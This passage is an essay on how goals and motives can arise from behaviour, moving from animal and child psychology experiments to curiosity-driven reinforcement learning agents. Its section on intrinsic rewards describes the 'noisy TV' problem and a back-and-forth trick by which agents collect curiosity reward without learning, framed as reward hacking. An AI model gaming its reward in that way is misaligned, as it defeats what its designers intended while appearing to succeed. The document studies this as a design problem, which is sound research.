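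Woodworth's main opponent was William McDougall, who traced motivation back to a short list of instincts, such as fear, hunger, curiosity and self-assertion. Woodworth objected that people do little well until they become absorbed in it. Pride may get a child to start singing lessons, but an unmusical child soon drops out, while a musical one carries on for the sake of the music. This example gives good reason to think that people's motives for starting and continuing can differ, but less reason to think that practice creates the new motive. Woodworth believed that a gift for music comes with an inborn interest in it, so pride may only have led the child to something she was always going to like.

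Games are a better example of Woodworth's point, since nobody is born wanting to play chess. He argued that general curiosity can't explain why one person is driven to chess and another to golf. Instead, people acquire a specific drive for each game as they learn it. He added that a mechanism acts as a drive only when it works fairly well but isn't yet automatic, because people enjoy difficulties that they can overcome. The dolphin calf that made her bubble game harder once she had mastered it fits this description.

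In *Dynamics of Behavior* (1958), Woodworth contrasted two theories of motivation. According to the need-primacy theory, all motives come from bodily needs such as hunger, and an animal explores or plays because doing so has served those needs. According to the behaviour-primacy theory, which he favoured, dealing with the environment is the basic motive, and hunger occasionally interrupts it. Georgene and John Seward, in their encyclopedia entry *Woodworth, Robert S*, trace the behaviour-primacy theory back to his 1918 claim.

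Woodworth's claim about chess is behaviour-first, but his later theory, behaviour-primacy, is closer to the goal-first side despite its name. In that theory, animals by nature want to deal with their surroundings, so they have this motive before they have done anything.

### Allport's functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) made Woodworth's idea the centre of a theory of personality. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A student who takes a course to please his parents may stay absorbed in the subject for life. Allport compared an adult's motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. The present motive is linked to the old one only by history and persists without it.

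He was mainly interested in people, but he also looked for examples in animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often still performed it after eating their fill. Rats trained to follow a long, difficult path kept using it for a time even after learning a short one.

One of Allport's animal examples is an experiment by W. C. Olson, who put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears and repeated the treatment four days later. The rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, Olson found no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. Allport conceded that the experiment didn't show whether the habit was permanent.

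In all these cases, a behaviour outlasted its original cause, but that is not enough to show a new motive. A mollusc that burrows with the tides will keep up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory, as Allport also reported, but it need not want to burrow. Olson's rats would be better evidence if they had found another way to rub their ears when something stopped them from using their paws.

Allport expected behaviourists to object that ordinary conditioning could explain his examples. On this view, an angler who has always fished in fine weather may feel like fishing whenever the sun comes out because the sun has become a trigger. Allport replied that this explanation makes people seem too passive, because someone with a strong interest seeks out chances to pursue it and overcomes obstacles.

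McDougall had raised the other objection in 1920. If mechanisms become drives, the skills people have practised most should motivate them most, yet people don't usually walk or get dressed just because they are good at it. Allport accepted this and restricted his claim to skills that are still imperfect. Someone learning to drive is eager to do it, but once practised, drives to get somewhere. Art, science and love can last as motives because nobody perfects them. Allport offered this as a correction to Woodworth, who had already set much the same limit in 1918.

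The restriction makes the theory more plausible but excludes some of the cases that most need explaining. Adult macaques still rub stones together, though they have presumably mastered it, and Allport admitted that some people simply like going for walks.

It is also hard to show that the original reward was the only one. Allport's sailor earned his living at sea, but he may have enjoyed the wind and the company from his first voyage. If so, his longing for the sea still has some of its original sources, even though he no longer earns his living there. The term "functional autonomy" describes a motive that has become independent of its original reward, but it doesn't explain how that happens. Allport knew that simple conditioning wouldn't explain it, because a dog trained to salivate at a bell stops doing so once food no longer follows it.

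At least five processes could lead an animal to pursue an activity as a goal. The activity could gain value because it leads to reward, become a habit, or be rewarding in itself. The animal could also infer the goal from its own behaviour, or invent one.

### Value learned from reward

Something that regularly comes before a reward can become rewarding too. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers use it when they repeatedly sound a clicker before giving an animal a treat, so that the animal learns to work for the click.

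Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, describe this process with the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of future reward from its current situation, s, and V(s′) is its estimate for the next situation. The reward it receives in between is r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. The bracket is the difference between what the agent found and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves to reduce that difference.

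Take one of Köhler's chimpanzees, and suppose that putting a box in place leads straight to fruit worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and nothing of value follows the fruit. The value of having the box in place starts at 0 and changes like this:

- After one rewarded trial: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- After a second: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75
- After a trial with no fruit: 0.75 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.75) = 0.375

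Each further trial without fruit halves the value again. After five such trials in a row, it is about 0.02.

Earlier steps can behave in a more surprising way. Suppose the chimpanzee has to pick up the box before putting it in place, and γ is 1. Picking up the box gains value from the step that follows it, so it lags behind:

| Trial | Fruit? | Value of picking up the box | Value of having it in place |
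|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| **2** | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **3** | No | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| **4** | No | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| **5** | No | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On the third trial, the value of picking up the box doubles even though the task has just stopped yielding fruit, but by the fifth trial both values are falling. Someone who stopped watching after the third trial might well mistake the animal's growing keenness on the early part of the task for functional autonomy.

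Learned value can last longer than this. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes 69 unrewarded trials to halve. Occasional rewards also maintain it. If fruit arrives on every third trial and the learning rate is 0.5, the value settles into a cycle of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. When macaques handle stones around feeding time, food may regularly renew the activity's learned value in this way.

Fears can last for a different reason. An animal that avoids a place never finds out that the place has become safe, so its low estimate of the place doesn't change. This could explain some of the phobias Allport offered as evidence. It can't explain an activity that the animal keeps performing, because the animal learns each time whether the reward still comes. If no reward of any kind ever comes, the activity's learned value has to fade. Learned value can make an activity a goal for a while, but it can't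 by itself produce the lasting independence Allport described.

### Habit

A habit is a learned tendency to respond to a situation in a certain way, and it need not involve thinking about the result. For example, people often switch on the light without thinking as they enter a room. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, points out that they may do this even when a baby is asleep there and they want the room to stay dark.

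To find out whether an animal is acting from habit, psychologists use an outcome-devaluation test:

1. They train a rat to press a lever for a food, such as sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they spoil the food for the rat, either by letting it eat as much as it likes or by making it ill after eating.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses, without giving it any food.

If the rat presses less, it must have connected the lever with the pellets and taken into account that it no longer wants them, whereas if it presses as much as before, it is probably acting from habit. The experimenters give no food in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn during that step that pressing now brings something nasty.

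Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned pellets with 100 lever presses pressed less after he made the pellets unpleasant, while rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing much as before. So with enough practice, a behaviour can continue after its original goal has lost its value, without gaining a new goal.

Allport thought that rats that performed a habit when full had acquired a new motive. By the logic of the devaluation test, the same behaviour suggests that they weren't pursuing the food, and possibly that they weren't pursuing anything. But the test can't distinguish a habit from a new motive, because a rat that had come to enjoy pressing a lever would also keep pressing it when full. To distinguish them, experimenters would have to move the lever behind a door and see whether the rat learned to open it, since a habit triggered by the sight of the lever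 would give the rat no reason to look for it.

Habit is also unlikely to last without reward. Cushman describes it as a store of values that actions have acquired from past reward. On that model, a habit that is no longer rewarded should weaken as other learned values do, though perhaps slowly, and the animal's situation may keep triggering it in the meantime.

A habit can lead to a goal because the animal keeps repeating the activity. A monkey that bangs stones from habit has many chances to discover a new sound or a better grip, but something other than habit must make these discoveries worth having.

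### Reward from the activity itself

In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave caged rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle, a hasp held shut by a hook and a pin. The monkeys learned to open it quickly and accurately, although they got no food for doing so. When the experimenters later put food inside, the monkeys made more mistakes. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) traces the phrase "intrinsic reward" to observations of monkeys working at puzzles without food rewards.

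Harlow concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things that is as basic as hunger and does not derive from it. On this goal-first explanation, the monkeys wanted to handle things before they had ever opened the puzzle. They kept getting better at the puzzle even though it never contained food. If handling things had gained its value by conditioning, through a lifetime of handling food, that value should have been fading.

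The result is weaker evidence about monkeys in general, because caged monkeys have little else to do, and boredom may have made a hasp more attractive than it would be in a forest. The term "manipulation drive" also adds little to the observation that monkeys like manipulating things. Woodworth had complained about the same use of "curiosity", which he considered a collective name for many separate interests.

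In 1959 the psychologist Robert White argued that play and exploration share a motive to increase competence, which he defined as an organism's ability to deal effectively with its environment. In his view, when an infant shakes a rattle, the reward is the feeling of having had an effect. The motive is strongest when hunger, fear and other urgent needs are absent, and it weakens once an object produces no new effects. White thought it evolved because the skills an animal picks up in its spare time help it later.

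White's theory, like Burghardt's surplus resource theory, predicts play when nothing urgent is going on. But White thinks selection favoured the enjoyment of having an effect because it leads to learning, whereas Burghardt thinks play could first have appeared without any benefit.

A reward from the activity itself explains lasting motives much more easily than learned value does. Suppose that putting the box in place gives the chimpanzee a small pleasure of 0.2 every time, in addition to the fruit. After two trials with fruit, the value of placing the box is 0.9 instead of 0.75. When the fruit stops, the value falls to 0.55, then 0.375, then 0.29, and eventually levels off at 0.2 instead of zero. The chimpanzee would keep stacking boxes whenever no other available activity had a higher value.

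In this example, the fruit gets the chimpanzee to try stacking and discover that it is fun, but doesn't create the pleasure. The behaviour therefore comes before the particular goal, as on the behaviour-first account, but the capacity to enjoy such things comes before both. Harlow's monkeys can be described in the same way. They were generally ready to fiddle with things, but had no wish to open that particular hasp until they had met it.

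White's theory still doesn't easily explain why an animal would keep enjoying a completely familiar activity. If enjoyment depends on new effects, it should fade as the effects become familiar. Old macaques could enjoy the feel of stones, and that enjoyment needn't wear off, or they might still be finding small variations that human observers don't notice.

### Inferring a goal from one's own behaviour

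People often make up reasons for their actions afterwards and then come to believe them. Cushman argues that this is useful, although most psychologists treat it as a failing. He reasons that instincts, habits and social norms guide behaviour without going through a person's beliefs and desires, and that they contain information deliberate reasoning can use.

His simplest example is an infant that crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant has no belief that heights are dangerous and no desire to avoid them. But if it interprets its own action as a rational choice, it may conclude that heights are dangerous, or start wanting to avoid them. The infant is wrong about why it pulled back, since instinct alone caused the movement. The new desire is still useful, because it can guide the infant in situations that the instinct doesn't cover.

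Behaviour comes before desire more fully in this process than in the other four. The individual acts, infers a desire that would have explained the act, and then acquires that desire.

The argument is harder to make for habits. Someone who habitually eats cake gains nothing by concluding that he likes cake, since he presumably learned that from the first bite. Cushman answers that habits can contain information about the steps towards a reward. A tennis player may habitually rush to the net after serving because doing so has won her points. If she works out what the habit is for, she gains a subgoal she can plan around. This explains how a habit could become a goal, but only one that serves another goal. If she stopped caring about winning, she would have no reason to rush to the net unless she had also come to value it for itself.

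An example with invented numbers shows how an inferred liking might become independent. A child thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that she likes banging stones. If she did like it, she would bang them on 80 per cent of occasions, and if she didn't, restlessness would still make her do it on 20 per cent. After she has banged them once, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

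The probability rises to 0.64 if she does it the next time and to 0.88 if she does it again the time after that. If she then adopts the liking she has inferred, she will bang stones more often and may count the extra banging as further evidence that she likes it. This cycle needs no outside reward, so the liking could persist where learned value would fade. A perfect reasoner would not count the same evidence twice, but Cushman claims only that people approximate rational inference.

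The child should infer much less from her banging if somebody pays her for it, because the payment explains why she does it. An experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) fits this prediction. Preschool children who had drawn pictures for a promised award later spent less of their free time drawing than children who hadn't expected one. Conditioned reinforcement alone would predict the opposite, since only the first group had learned to expect a reward for drawing.

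Critics have questioned whether rationalization is as useful as Cushman thinks. Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that people rationalize to protect their reputations, and that the data don't show that it improves their reasoning or decisions. Another commentary, *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), objects that evolution does not guarantee that rationalizations are mostly right. Neither objection rules out that people come to desire something because they have done it, which could happen even if it did them no good.

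### Whether choosing changes what a monkey wants

Experiments with monkeys can test whether acting changes desires without concern for reputation affecting the result. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) gave six capuchins a choice between two colours of M&M that they had seemed to like equally. Each monkey then chose ten times between the colour it had rejected and a third colour that it had seemed to like just as much. The monkeys took the third colour 60 per cent of the time, as though rejecting a colour had made them like it less. When the experimenters had given them one of the first two colours instead of letting them choose, they took the third only 38.3 per cent of the time.

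Chen (2008), in *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, showed that results of this kind can appear even if choosing changes nothing. Suppose that a monkey has a slight preference among the colours which the first test was too crude to detect. It chooses red over blue, so it must like red better. The third colour, green, can then come in one of three places:

- Red, blue, green
- Red, green, blue
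- Green, red, blue

If the three rankings are equally likely, the monkey will prefer green to blue two times out of three. Its first choice revealed something about the tastes it already had, and the experimenters could mistake this for a change in those tastes. In *Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Jane Risen extended the criticism to experiments in which people rate objects before and after choosing between them.

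Chen's argument can easily account for the 60 per cent, but not for everything in the experiment. In the first session without a choice, each monkey received the colour it had chosen two months earlier, so the leftover colour was the same as before. A fixed ranking would predict the same preference both times. The difference between the conditions didn't detectably vary between pairs of sessions. However, more than half of the overall difference came from the monkeys' unusual liking for a colour that the experimenter had withheld, which isn't evidence that choosing makes an animal value something less.

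Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, then designed a test in which the first choice couldn't reveal a preference. An experimenter showed a capuchin two Skittles of different colours and seemed to hide both in a box of wood shavings, but secretly kept one back. The monkey searched and found the other. The experimenter then pretended to take the missing sweet out of the shavings, so that the monkey would think it had chosen between the two. When seven capuchins later chose between the colour of the sweet kept back and a new colour, they took the new one 60 per cent of the time. After a version in which the experimenter openly hid only one sweet, they took the new one 49 per cent of the time.

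The design answers Chen's criticism, but the result is weak. Sixty per cent is only ten percentage points above chance. Egan and colleagues report p values of 0.055 for the comparison with chance and 0.03 for the difference between conditions. These figures match one-sided tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. Two-sided tests on the same statistics give about 0.11 and 0.07, so neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

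The evidence from children is stronger. In the same paper, 96 four-year-olds took a toy from a stocking without looking. Half of them chose between two hidden toys, and 32 of these 48 later preferred a toy from another stocking to the one they had left behind. The experimenter told the other 48 which toy to take, and only 17 of them showed the same preference. A blind choice can't reflect a preference for a colour, so Chen's argument doesn't apply. But some of the difference between the groups may come from children wanting a toy that the experimenter hadn't let them have.

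Adults seem to change their preferences too. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations. People who thought they had picked Greece came to like it more. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined studies that used methods designed to avoid Chen and Risen's problem, and concluded that the effect is real.

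So acting can probably change what people want, and it may do so in monkeys. But a slight shift in preference between two sweets is much weaker than a desire that keeps someone seeking out an activity for years. An inferred liking would have to grow with repetition to explain that desire, and these experiments with monkeys and children tested only the effect of a single choice.

### Goals that people make up

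People can also take up a goal without having done anything like it before. In *Explore, Exploit, Create* (Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues, 2021), 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight were free to play as they liked. Both groups invented many different goals, planned how to reach them, and put some effort into doing so, although they got no reward.

Diggs-Galligan and colleagues think that human play is often about creating goals. They argue against the view that children play in order to form an accurate picture of the world. If that were so, children should prefer whatever teaches them most for the least effort. The earlier finding that preschoolers take on needless effort in play, but act efficiently when given a plain task, also supports the researchers' view.

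These results are stronger evidence that people invent goals than of why they do. A sample of nineteen children whose ages span six years is too small to show much about how the ability develops. Adults in a laboratory may also guess that the researchers hope to see inventive behavior, which would be a kind of outside incentive. A player who sets herself a pointless challenge may still learn something about her own abilities.

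Adopting a goal can make otherwise neutral outcomes rewarding. Molinaro and Collins report that people can immediately value a new outcome of this kind, and learn from it, if it fits what they are trying to do. A child who decides to step only on the red tiles is pleased when she lands on one, although red tiles have never brought her any reward. Conditioned reinforcement is too slow to explain this, because she values landing on a red tile before she has ever done it.

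Within a single game, the goal comes first, since the child picks the target and then acts. But the goal serves no earlier need, and nothing suggests that selection favoured stepping on red tiles. A general ability to adopt goals may have evolved instead, together with some enjoyment in reaching them. Without that enjoyment, it would be hard to explain why the child bothers to finish.

People can also take up a goal after seeing someone else pursue it, which Molinaro and Collins describe as "goal contagion". The infant dolphin that practised bubble rings after watching older dolphins may have done something similar.

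### Telling the processes apart in an animal

The five processes can all produce an animal that seems devoted to an activity with no outside payoff. They should look different if researchers follow the animal from the beginning and then change its circumstances. Suppose that monkeys learn to drop pebbles down a pipe:

| Process | Before any food has followed | After food stops for good | When a new latch blocks access to the pebbles |
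|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned value** | No seeking | Seeking fades with each unrewarded try | The monkey learns to open the latch, while the value lasts |
| **Habit** | No regular response | The response weakens, perhaps slowly | The monkey doesn't work to reach the pebbles |
| **Reward from the activity** | Seeking starts within a few tries | Seeking levels off above zero | The monkey learns to open the latch |
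| **Inference** | Seeking grows after the monkey has acted without an obvious reason | Seeking can persist | The monkey learns to open the latch |
| **Invention** | The monkey tries for a new target of its own | Food makes little difference | The monkey finds another way or sets a new target |

The most useful comparison group would be monkeys that have the pebbles and the pipe but never get food for using them. If they soon play with the pebbles as much as the trained monkeys do after the food stops, the activity is rewarding in itself, and the food only introduced the trained monkeys to it. If the trained monkeys still play more after months, their training has given them an extra motivation to play. Slow learning could explain the difference at first, so researchers would have to check whether it was still shrinking.

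The latch can distinguish habit from the other explanations only if it is unlike anything the monkeys have opened before. Researchers should also let the monkeys eat their fill beforehand and keep food out of the test, because a hungry monkey might open the latch in the hope of getting a nut.

Inference is the hardest process to detect, because it looks like enjoyment from the outside. Researchers could lead some monkeys to believe they had chosen between two pipes and assign the others a pipe, with both groups dropping the same number of pebbles for the same amount of food. If the monkeys that believed they had chosen then worked harder to reach their pipe, neither food nor practice could explain the difference. The effect in capuchins was so small that this experiment would probably need dozens of monkeys rather than seven.

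An observer can't tell whether a monkey has invented a game without knowing what it is aiming at, and the monkey can't explain the rules. A monkey that drops pebbles into a bucket, a puddle and a boot might be choosing new targets or just dropping pebbles. The evidence for invention would be stronger if the monkey kept aiming at the boot after several misses, moved closer or changed its grip, and chose a harder target once it had succeeded.

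## How artificial agents are made to explore, and when they learn to by themselves

Researchers can't directly observe what a macaque finds rewarding, but the designer of an artificial agent writes its reward. Researchers can therefore give the agent a motive to explore, leave that motive out, or let goals develop from whatever the agent happens to do.

### Rewards for surprise and for learning

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it act at random now and then. This works badly when reward is rare, since an agent that needs twenty correct moves in a row will hardly ever make them by chance. Many designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent gets for its own activity or learning rather than for an external result.

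A common choice is prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

The bars stand for the distance between the two. The agent goes where its model fails, the model improves there, and the agent moves on.

In *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent of this kind in a simulated room with an object it could push and spin. The agent got no outside reward. One network was trained to infer which action the agent had taken from what it saw before and after, and the agent favoured actions that a second network predicted the first would get wrong. The agent first learned how its own movements changed its view. Once that was easy, it turned to the object, eventually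 interacting with it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for an agent that moved at random. When there were two objects, it brought them together and played with both.

Nothing else in the room moved, so only the object could still surprise the agent. Prediction error works less well as a reward if there is also a screen showing random pictures. The model can't learn to predict them, so the error never falls and the agent keeps watching. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this "noisy TV" problem as reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer intended. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) says leaves moving in the wind could have the same effect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put a noisy TV in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent learned its way through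 the maze far more slowly, though in some long runs it eventually reached the goal consistently.

A reward for learning progress avoids the trap by paying for a fall in error instead of the error itself. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) gives a simple version:

learning progress = earlier average error − later average error

Suppose that an agent can visit a box with buttons, which always work in the same way, or a screen of random pictures. With invented numbers:

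| Visit | Error at the box | Error at the screen | Progress at the box | Progress at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| **2** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **3** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from the box on the first visit, but more from the screen on every later visit. If the agent is rewarded for progress instead, it gets more from the box until it has mastered it. After that, neither gives any reward.

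The formula averages recent errors wherever they occurred, so an agent can earn reward without learning anything. When it turns from the screen to the familiar box, its error drops from 5 to almost nothing, which counts as progress, so it can earn reward by going back and forth. One remedy is to test the current model and an older copy of it on the same observation, so that looking elsewhere earns no reward. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a study of curious robots, describes a method of this kind.

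*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* used prediction errors instead of learning progress, because in 2017 there seemed to be no practical way to measure learning progress. Its agent gets reward only for errors in predicting things that its actions can affect. It therefore ignores leaves moving in the wind, but not a television that it can control with a remote, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out.

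The choice of reward formula can decide whether an agent learns anything. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a grid of 900 squares that show 200-pixel pictures. Half the squares always show the same picture, while the other half show a new random one at every visit. The researchers compared several rewards, including two that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed in 1991. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the predictable squares was 7.11 with one of Schmidhuber's rewards and 2.94 with the other. Guessing halfway between black and white for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07, so the agent with the first reward had learned almost nothing about the predictable squares.

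### Why evolution might reward opening empty boxes

In all these systems, a designer built in the motive before the behaviour appeared. Singh, Lewis and colleagues propose in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that natural selection built it into animals. They deny that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, and the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without further pairing with food, whereas a learned value should fade.

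In their proposal, evolution searches for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the life an agent leads when it learns with reward function r in one of the environments its kind may meet, and F(h) is its fitness over that life. E is the average over environments and lives, and "arg max" gives the r that makes this average largest. Evolution selects for good reward functions over generations, while the animal learns good behaviour within its lifetime. A function that rewards useful steps along the way, as well as fitness itself (such as food eaten or young raised), may produce more fitness than one that rewards fitness alone, because the animal learns those steps sooner.

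Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the corners. An agent has to open a closed box and eat in the very next step, before the prey escapes. An open box shuts again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the total amount eaten. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food at all in the first 10,000. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version gave these rewards:

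| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, with a box just opening | −0.01 |
| Hungry otherwise | −0.05 |

During the half of its life without food, an agent that opens a box every ten steps gets an average reward of −0.046 per step instead of −0.05. This small difference is enough to make it run between the boxes and open them, so when food arrives, it already knows how to reach and open them. With the best reward function that rewarded only eating, agents mostly stayed beside one box and ate less over their lives. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often failed to stop and eat.

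The agent in this experiment opens empty boxes without expecting food, but its reward for opening boxes was selected because opening them leads to food later. This is a working model of the goal-first account, and it shows that selection can favour a reward for play. It is much weaker evidence that selection did so in animals. Singh and colleagues chose how quickly the boxes shut so that running between them would be useful. Their reward functions could depend only on hunger and whether the boxes were open, so the search had little opportunity to produce a reward for something useless.

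Researchers could test the byproduct account in the same grid by adding a third box that never holds food and allowing only reward functions that treat all boxes alike. Selection for opening the useful boxes would then also produce agents that like opening the empty one. Macaques may handle stones for a similar reason, if evolution gave them a general liking for handling small objects.

Engineers have also used two nested searches to design curiosity. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Alet and colleagues searched a large space of short programs for good exploration bonuses, training an agent with each program they tried. Some of the programs they found worked better than human-designed bonuses.

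### Goals that come from outcomes

An agent can also start acting without any target, even when its designer has a purpose in mind. In motor babbling, a robot sends random commands to its motors, much as a baby waves its arms about, and records what happens. Once it has enough records, it can look up which command produced a given result.

Random movement is a poor way to discover rare results. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) give the example of a jointed arm and a ball. Very few random movements touch the ball, so the robot mostly learns about movements that miss it. Their robot starts with a few random movements, then mixes random movements with attempts to reach targets it sets itself.

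Even targets chosen at random help a robot arm explore, including impossible ones. Suppose the arm has never pushed a ball further than 20 centimetres and draws a target of 50. It varies the movement that came closest, and one of these variations may push the ball 25 centimetres. The arm's controller also stores every result for use with other targets, so an attempt to push the ball right may teach it how to push the ball left.

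In earlier systems, engineers had to specify what a target was, such as a pair of coordinates for the ball. Péré and colleagues let the robot learn this from pictures. The robot first watched an object change position, without acting on it, while a neural network learned to compress each picture into a few numbers. It then picked points in this compressed space as its targets. With some kinds of network, its results were about as varied as when engineers defined the targets.

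This robot's goals come from outcomes it has observed but did not produce itself. In that respect, it is more like the infant dolphin that watched older dolphins blow rings than like a dolphin that discovers rings by accident.

Hindsight relabelling makes use of the agent's own accidents. Suppose that an agent starts at position 0 on a line, aims for position 10, and has reached position 7 when its time runs out. It gets a reward only for reaching its target, so this attempt earns nothing, and an ordinary learning rule would get nothing from it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, store the attempt again as though the target had been 7:

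| | Target in the record | Result | Reward for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original record** | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| **Relabelled record** | 7 | 7 | 1 |

From the relabelled record, the agent learns that moving right from position 6 is a way to reach 7. The new target needn't be the final position. *GCHR* (2025) defines the possible targets for a step at time t as

{φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}

where s_t′ is the situation at time t′, T is the end of the attempt, and φ picks out the part of the situation that counts as an outcome, which here is the position. The step from 3 to 4 can therefore count as practice for reaching 4, 5, 6 or 7.

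The target is one of the inputs to the agent's network, so what the agent learns about reaching 7 can help it reach 8. As the agent gets further along the line, the relabelled targets tend to come closer to the one the designer wanted, which *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes as an implicit curriculum. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects, with a reward that depended only on success or failure. Relabelling was crucial to the training's success, and the trained system could also control a physical robot.

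The method resembles Cushman's account of rationalization, in which a person acts and then infers a desire that would explain the act. But relabelling only teaches the agent to reach 7 when somebody gives it that target, and doesn't give it any new desire to go there. For 7 to become a goal, something has to choose it. If the agent picks its own targets from places it has already reached, it can arrive at 7 by accident and later work to return. This is the closest any of these systems comes to the behaviour-first account.

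Even that system is partly goal-first. The designer chose a learning rule that rewards the agent for hitting targets, decided how it picks them, and chose φ. If φ records only position, a squeak the agent makes on the way to 7 can never become a target. The agent's tendency to pursue goals at all therefore comes from the designer, even though the particular goals come from its behaviour. Harlow's monkeys were in a similar position with the hasp.

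### Exploring only because it pays

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that designers needn't supply curiosity, because agents will learn to explore wherever exploring increases their reward, and only there. On this view, curiosity helps an agent only if the world is unpredictable enough for there to be something to learn, but not so unpredictable that the knowledge is useless. The agent must also be able to remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough to benefit.

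Gwern thinks play exists because brains can't be copied. A kitten has to learn to pounce from scratch because it can't copy what an adult cat has learned. But a robot cat could start with an expert's network. If that network had trained in thousands of slightly different simulated bodies, it would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new one. Robots could also pool their raw experience, so each could learn from what the others had done.

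A population of robots that share a network could explore even if none of them were curious. Each robot could act on one theory of how the world works until it succeeded or failed, and the network would learn from the results. The network could also learn from random actions and from the huge amount of video of people doing foolish things.

With copying, not every robot has to explore, but some system still has to find things out before there is an expert to copy. Gwern accepts this and places the exploration in simulations, human data or the fleet as a whole. The argument about play is weaker because it assumes that kittens play to practise, which Caro's experiment gives reason to doubt. If play is a byproduct of something else, an agent that doesn't need practice might still play. But robots would lack several of the proposed causes of play, such as immature movements and a parent that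 provides food and safety.

Experiments in meta-learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, can test Gwern's claim about exploration. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to choose between three levers that paid out with different probabilities. They gave it no bonus for exploring. The probabilities stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the score of a player that knows the best lever, the model scored as follows:

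| Average rounds before the levers changed | Score |
|---|---|
| **30** | 0.70 |
| **10** | 0.51 |
| **3** | 0.33 |
| **1** | 0.04 |

Information about a lever or an unknown patch is worth more when there is more time to use it. The model also needed enough memory. When Rentschler and Roberts cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its history) to 32, its score fell from 0.70 to about zero. In a small grid with holes and a hidden goal, a cut to 256 tokens was enough to lower its score from 0.67 to 0.12. The model sometimes stopped exploring after finding the goal by chance, as we would expect if it explored only for reward.

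These results support Gwern, with the qualification that the researchers supplied the exploration, though they didn't reward it. The training data consisted of random actions, so the model saw what each lever could do whether or not it would have tried that lever itself.

Agents that have to gather their own training data may not learn to explore, even when exploring would increase their total reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which an agent that can't yet use information gets no benefit from collecting it, and an agent that doesn't collect information can't learn to use it. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods that train for total reward fail to explore when exploring lowers the reward at first. Both papers avoid the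 problem by training exploration and exploitation separately.

Rentschler and Roberts also found that the model explored when they trained it to maximize reward in the current round only, which gave it no reason to gather information for later rounds. It still tried different levers at first and varied its choices less as evidence accumulated, and its score hardly fell. They suggest that the model's estimates of each lever vary at random when it has little evidence, which makes its choices vary too. If so, the exploration is a useful byproduct of how the network handles uncertainty. They have not established the mechanism, and the effect was weaker in the grid, where ignoring later episodes cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that agents explore only if exploring has been rewarded.

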